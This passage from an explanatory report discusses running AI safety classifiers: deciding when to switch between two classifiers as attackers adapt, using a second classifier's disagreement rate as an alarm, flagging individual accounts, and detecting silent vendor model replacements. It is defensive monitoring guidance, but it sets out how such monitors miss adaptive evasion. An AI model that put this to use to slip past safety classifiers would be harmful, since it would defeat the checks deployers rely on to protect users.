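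The deployer should also decide in advance when to switch back from B to A. Attackers will be adapting to B by then, so A's results in shadow mode will look too good. A deployer that switches back whenever A is slightly ahead could keep going back and forth for no benefit. It should require a lead large enough to outweigh this bias, or a specific fault in B that it can reproduce.

A second classifier can also serve as an alarm. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) recommends measuring how often the two classifiers normally disagree on harmless traffic, setting an alarm level in advance, and reacting only to sustained disagreement. The second classifier should be one that attackers haven't been trying to evade. In the example, a few extra disagreements a day wouldn't stand out among the usual 8,000, so the deployer would have to look at individual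 accounts. If A alone flags 5 of an account's 20 requests, this is very unlikely to be chance, since A alone normally flags 0.4 per cent of harmless requests. The user may still be harmless, for instance a student whose questions are all about the same sensitive subject.

A deployer that rents its classifier may be unable to return to it after switching. Four of the five models that Ma and colleagues studied were due for retirement within months, and OpenAI had twice updated the model behind one of its product names without any change visible to customers. If a vendor can replace A at any time, even a deployer that stays with A needs to run a fixed set of test requests every day to detect a replacement.
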